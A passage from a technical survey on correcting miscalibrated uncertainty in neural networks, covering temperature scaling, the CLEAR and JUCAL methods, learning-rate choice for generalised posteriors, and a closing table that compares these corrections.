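For classifiers, the usual correction is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a number for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T. Applied to the averaged probabilities of a Bayesian network, this gives

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

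The developer chooses the temperature T that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels in a calibration set. Unlike cooling the posterior, which changes the distribution over weights, this is done after training and changes only the forecasts.

Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to 69%, 21% and 10%, so a 95% label set grows from two labels to three. The labels stay in the same order, so the network's accuracy does not change. The method makes confidence match accuracy better on average, but it does not guarantee coverage. A developer can still apply conformal prediction to the rescaled probabilities afterwards.

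### Scaling the two kinds of uncertainty separately

One factor is not enough if the network misjudges noise and model uncertainty by different amounts. For example, take a network whose intervals have these half-widths:

| | Noise part | Model uncertainty part | Stated total | Correct total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild hours | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hot hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

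Multiplying the width of every interval by 1.9 would correct the intervals for hot hours but make those for mild hours almost twice as wide as necessary. Multiplying the noise part by 0.8 and the uncertainty part by 3 corrects the intervals for both.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, choose two such factors from data for regression. Their interval is

f(x) ± [γ₁ × aleatoric width(x) + γ₂ × epistemic width(x)]

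The method tests more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁. For each one, it finds the smallest γ₁ at which the intervals cover the required share of calibration cases. It then picks the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value.

Azizi and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 17 datasets, mostly with tree-based models, and compared widths after rescaling every method to 95% coverage on the test data. Intervals based only on epistemic uncertainty were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's on average, and those based only on aleatoric uncertainty (noise) were 28.3% wider. But when they fitted the noise model to the main model's residuals, as CLEAR does, the noise-only intervals were only 3% wider. Most of CLEAR's gain over the noise-only method therefore came from a better noise estimate rather than from the second factor.

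In tests with neural networks, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6% narrower than those from a deep ensemble's spread alone, and 13.4% narrower than those from a network that estimated only the noise. The second factor's benefit was easier to see in simulations with one input. The noise-only intervals covered too little where data were sparse, while the coverage of CLEAR's intervals stayed near the target whether data were sparse or plentiful.

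The ratio can also show which kind of uncertainty dominates. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the epistemic part was 0.03 times the aleatoric part with two inputs and 7.7 times with all the inputs. With all the inputs but only 20% of the training data, it was 250 times. Theory predicts both increases, but the last figure should be treated with caution because the ratio of the factors had reached the largest value on its grid. The method had therefore almost discarded its noise estimate, although house prices surely contain some noise.

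CLEAR's standard version uses the same data to choose the ratio and set the width, so the conformal proof does not strictly apply. A second version uses separate data for the two steps. All the calibration sets had at least 150 cases. Azizi and colleagues warn that two factors could overfit a smaller set.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, apply the same idea to ensembles of classifiers. If fₘ(x) holds the logits of network m and f̄(x) is their average over the M networks, the corrected forecast is

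(1/M) Σₘ softmax( [f̄(x) + c₂ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))] / c₁ )

where softmax converts logits into probabilities. The constant c₁ is a temperature for each network, and c₂ stretches or shrinks their disagreement. With two labels and c₁ = 1, say that two networks give the first label log-odds of 1 and 3. Their average probability is 84%. Setting c₂ to 3 moves the log-odds to −1 and 5, and the average drops to 63%. If both networks give log-odds of 2, the probability stays at 88% whatever c₂ is. The correction thus lowers confidence mainly where the networks disagree.

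Heiss and colleagues chose both constants to maximize the log-likelihood of calibration data. They tested ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models on six text datasets and six reduced versions of them, as well as image classifiers. Compared with existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and the size of label sets by up to 20%. On most text datasets, an ensemble of 5 corrected with JUCAL beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50 and needed about a tenth of the computation for each prediction.

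They compared the sizes of label sets at equal coverage, usually 99%. The method's sets were smaller and therefore more informative, but this does not show that sets with a stated coverage of 99% contain the true label 99% of the time. They write that the method extends easily to Bayesian neural networks, with sampled networks in place of ensemble members, but their experiments used ensembles.

Both methods need the networks to disagree where they are likely to be wrong. In the simulation by Grefsrud and colleagues described earlier, most networks assigned nearly all the probability to the wrong class far from the data. If the networks hardly disagree, even a large factor may leave the forecast overconfident.

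### Weighting the likelihood

Scaling and conformal methods correct forecasts of observations. An engineer who needs an interval for a parameter or for the function can change the posterior instead. A generalised posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

p_η(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^η p(w)

A rate below 1 gives the data less weight and widens the posterior. A rate of η is the same as a likelihood temperature of 1/η, so the temperature of 4 that restored the constant's coverage in the earlier noise example corresponds to η = 1/4. Intervals for new readings are still calculated with the wrong noise level.

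In practice the right rate is unknown. Wu and Martin compared four rules for choosing it:

- SafeBayes, the remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen proposed, picks the rate whose posterior best predicts each observation from the earlier ones.
- A rule by Holmes and Walker matches the information expected from one observation to what it would be under a correct model.
- A rule by Lyddon and co-authors matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which imitates new data sets by randomly reweighting the original data.
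- Generalised posterior calibration, by Syring and Martin, aims at coverage directly. It resamples the data many times, computes a credible region for each resample and counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. It then adjusts η until the share is 95%.

The table gives the measured coverage of 95% credible regions. The first four rows are for the coefficients of a linear regression. The last two are for the improvement in a medical measurement above which patients are more likely than not to report that a treatment worked. This threshold was estimated with a logistic curve of the wrong shape.

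| Error in the model | Observations | Posterior calibration | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon and co-authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly uneven noise | 100 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Severely uneven noise | 100 | 98% | 87% | 80% | 38% |
| Severely uneven noise | 400 | 95% | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 100 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 81% |
| Very wrong curve | 100 | 74% | 75% | 73% | 73% |
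| Very wrong curve | 400 | 24% | 29% | 23% | 24% |

Posterior calibration was the most reliable rule when only the noise model was wrong, though nobody has proved that it gives valid coverage. No rule helped when the curve was very wrong, because the learning rate changes the posterior's width but hardly moves its centre. More data then narrowed the interval around a wrong value. Wu and Martin solved this by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that defines the medical threshold directly. With that loss, posterior calibration gave about 96% coverage at both sample sizes.

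A single rate also cannot suit every parameter. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) points out that one rate can match the whole sampling covariance only if the matrices J and V from the section on the likelihood are proportional. In the example with a quiet and a noisy half, the posterior variance for each mean was 10/n, but the real variances were 2/n and 18/n, so the quiet half needs a rate of 5 and the noisy half 0.56. The paper instead proposes shifting and rescaling the posterior samples using an estimate of the sandwich covariance. Simulations in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) show the same difficulty, as raising the rate reduced coverage much more for some parameters than for others.

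Recent work has mainly made choosing the learning rate faster or safer. Onizuka (2026, *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*) derives a formula that can give a lower rate than a common matching rule, which reduces the risk of intervals that are too narrow. Sugasawa (2026, *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*) speeds up posterior calibration by reweighting one set of samples and sampling again only when the reweighting becomes unreliable. The method targets average coverage across parameters, so the intervals for some parameters may still have too little coverage. Sugasawa describes the justification for the method as heuristic.

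These methods are hard to apply to a large network. Posterior calibration in its original form requires computing a new posterior for every resample and every candidate rate. The sandwich formula requires an invertible V, and V is not invertible when the network has redundant hidden units. An engineer could calibrate the interval for the function's value at a few chosen inputs instead of the intervals for the weights, but the rate that works for one input may not work for another.

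### The corrections compared

| Method | Data needed | Coverage gained | Remaining assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 19 held-out cases for 95% intervals, and about 1,000 for stable coverage | Marginal, for new observations | Calibration and future cases are exchangeable |
| Conformal prediction within groups | At least 19 cases in each group | Marginal within each group | Cases are exchangeable within each group |
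| Weighted conformal prediction | Held-out cases, and inputs from the new population | Marginal in the new population | The weights are right and the response has not changed |
| Full conformal prediction with reweighted samples | Training data only | Approximately marginal, for new observations | Exchangeable cases, good posterior samples and a suitable grid |
| Temperature scaling | Held-out labels | None guaranteed, but confidence matches accuracy better on average | One factor suits all inputs, and future cases resemble the held-out ones |
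| CLEAR | Held-out cases, at least 150 in the tests | Approximately marginal, and often closer to nominal where data are sparse | Exchangeable cases, and disagreement that grows where errors do |
| JUCAL | A large set of held-out labels | None guaranteed, but smaller label sets at equal coverage | Future cases resemble the held-out ones, and disagreement grows where errors do |
| Generalised posterior with bootstrap calibration | Training data, with many refits or reweightings | Approximately frequentist, for parameters or the function | The posterior centres on the right value, and one rate suits every quantity of interest |
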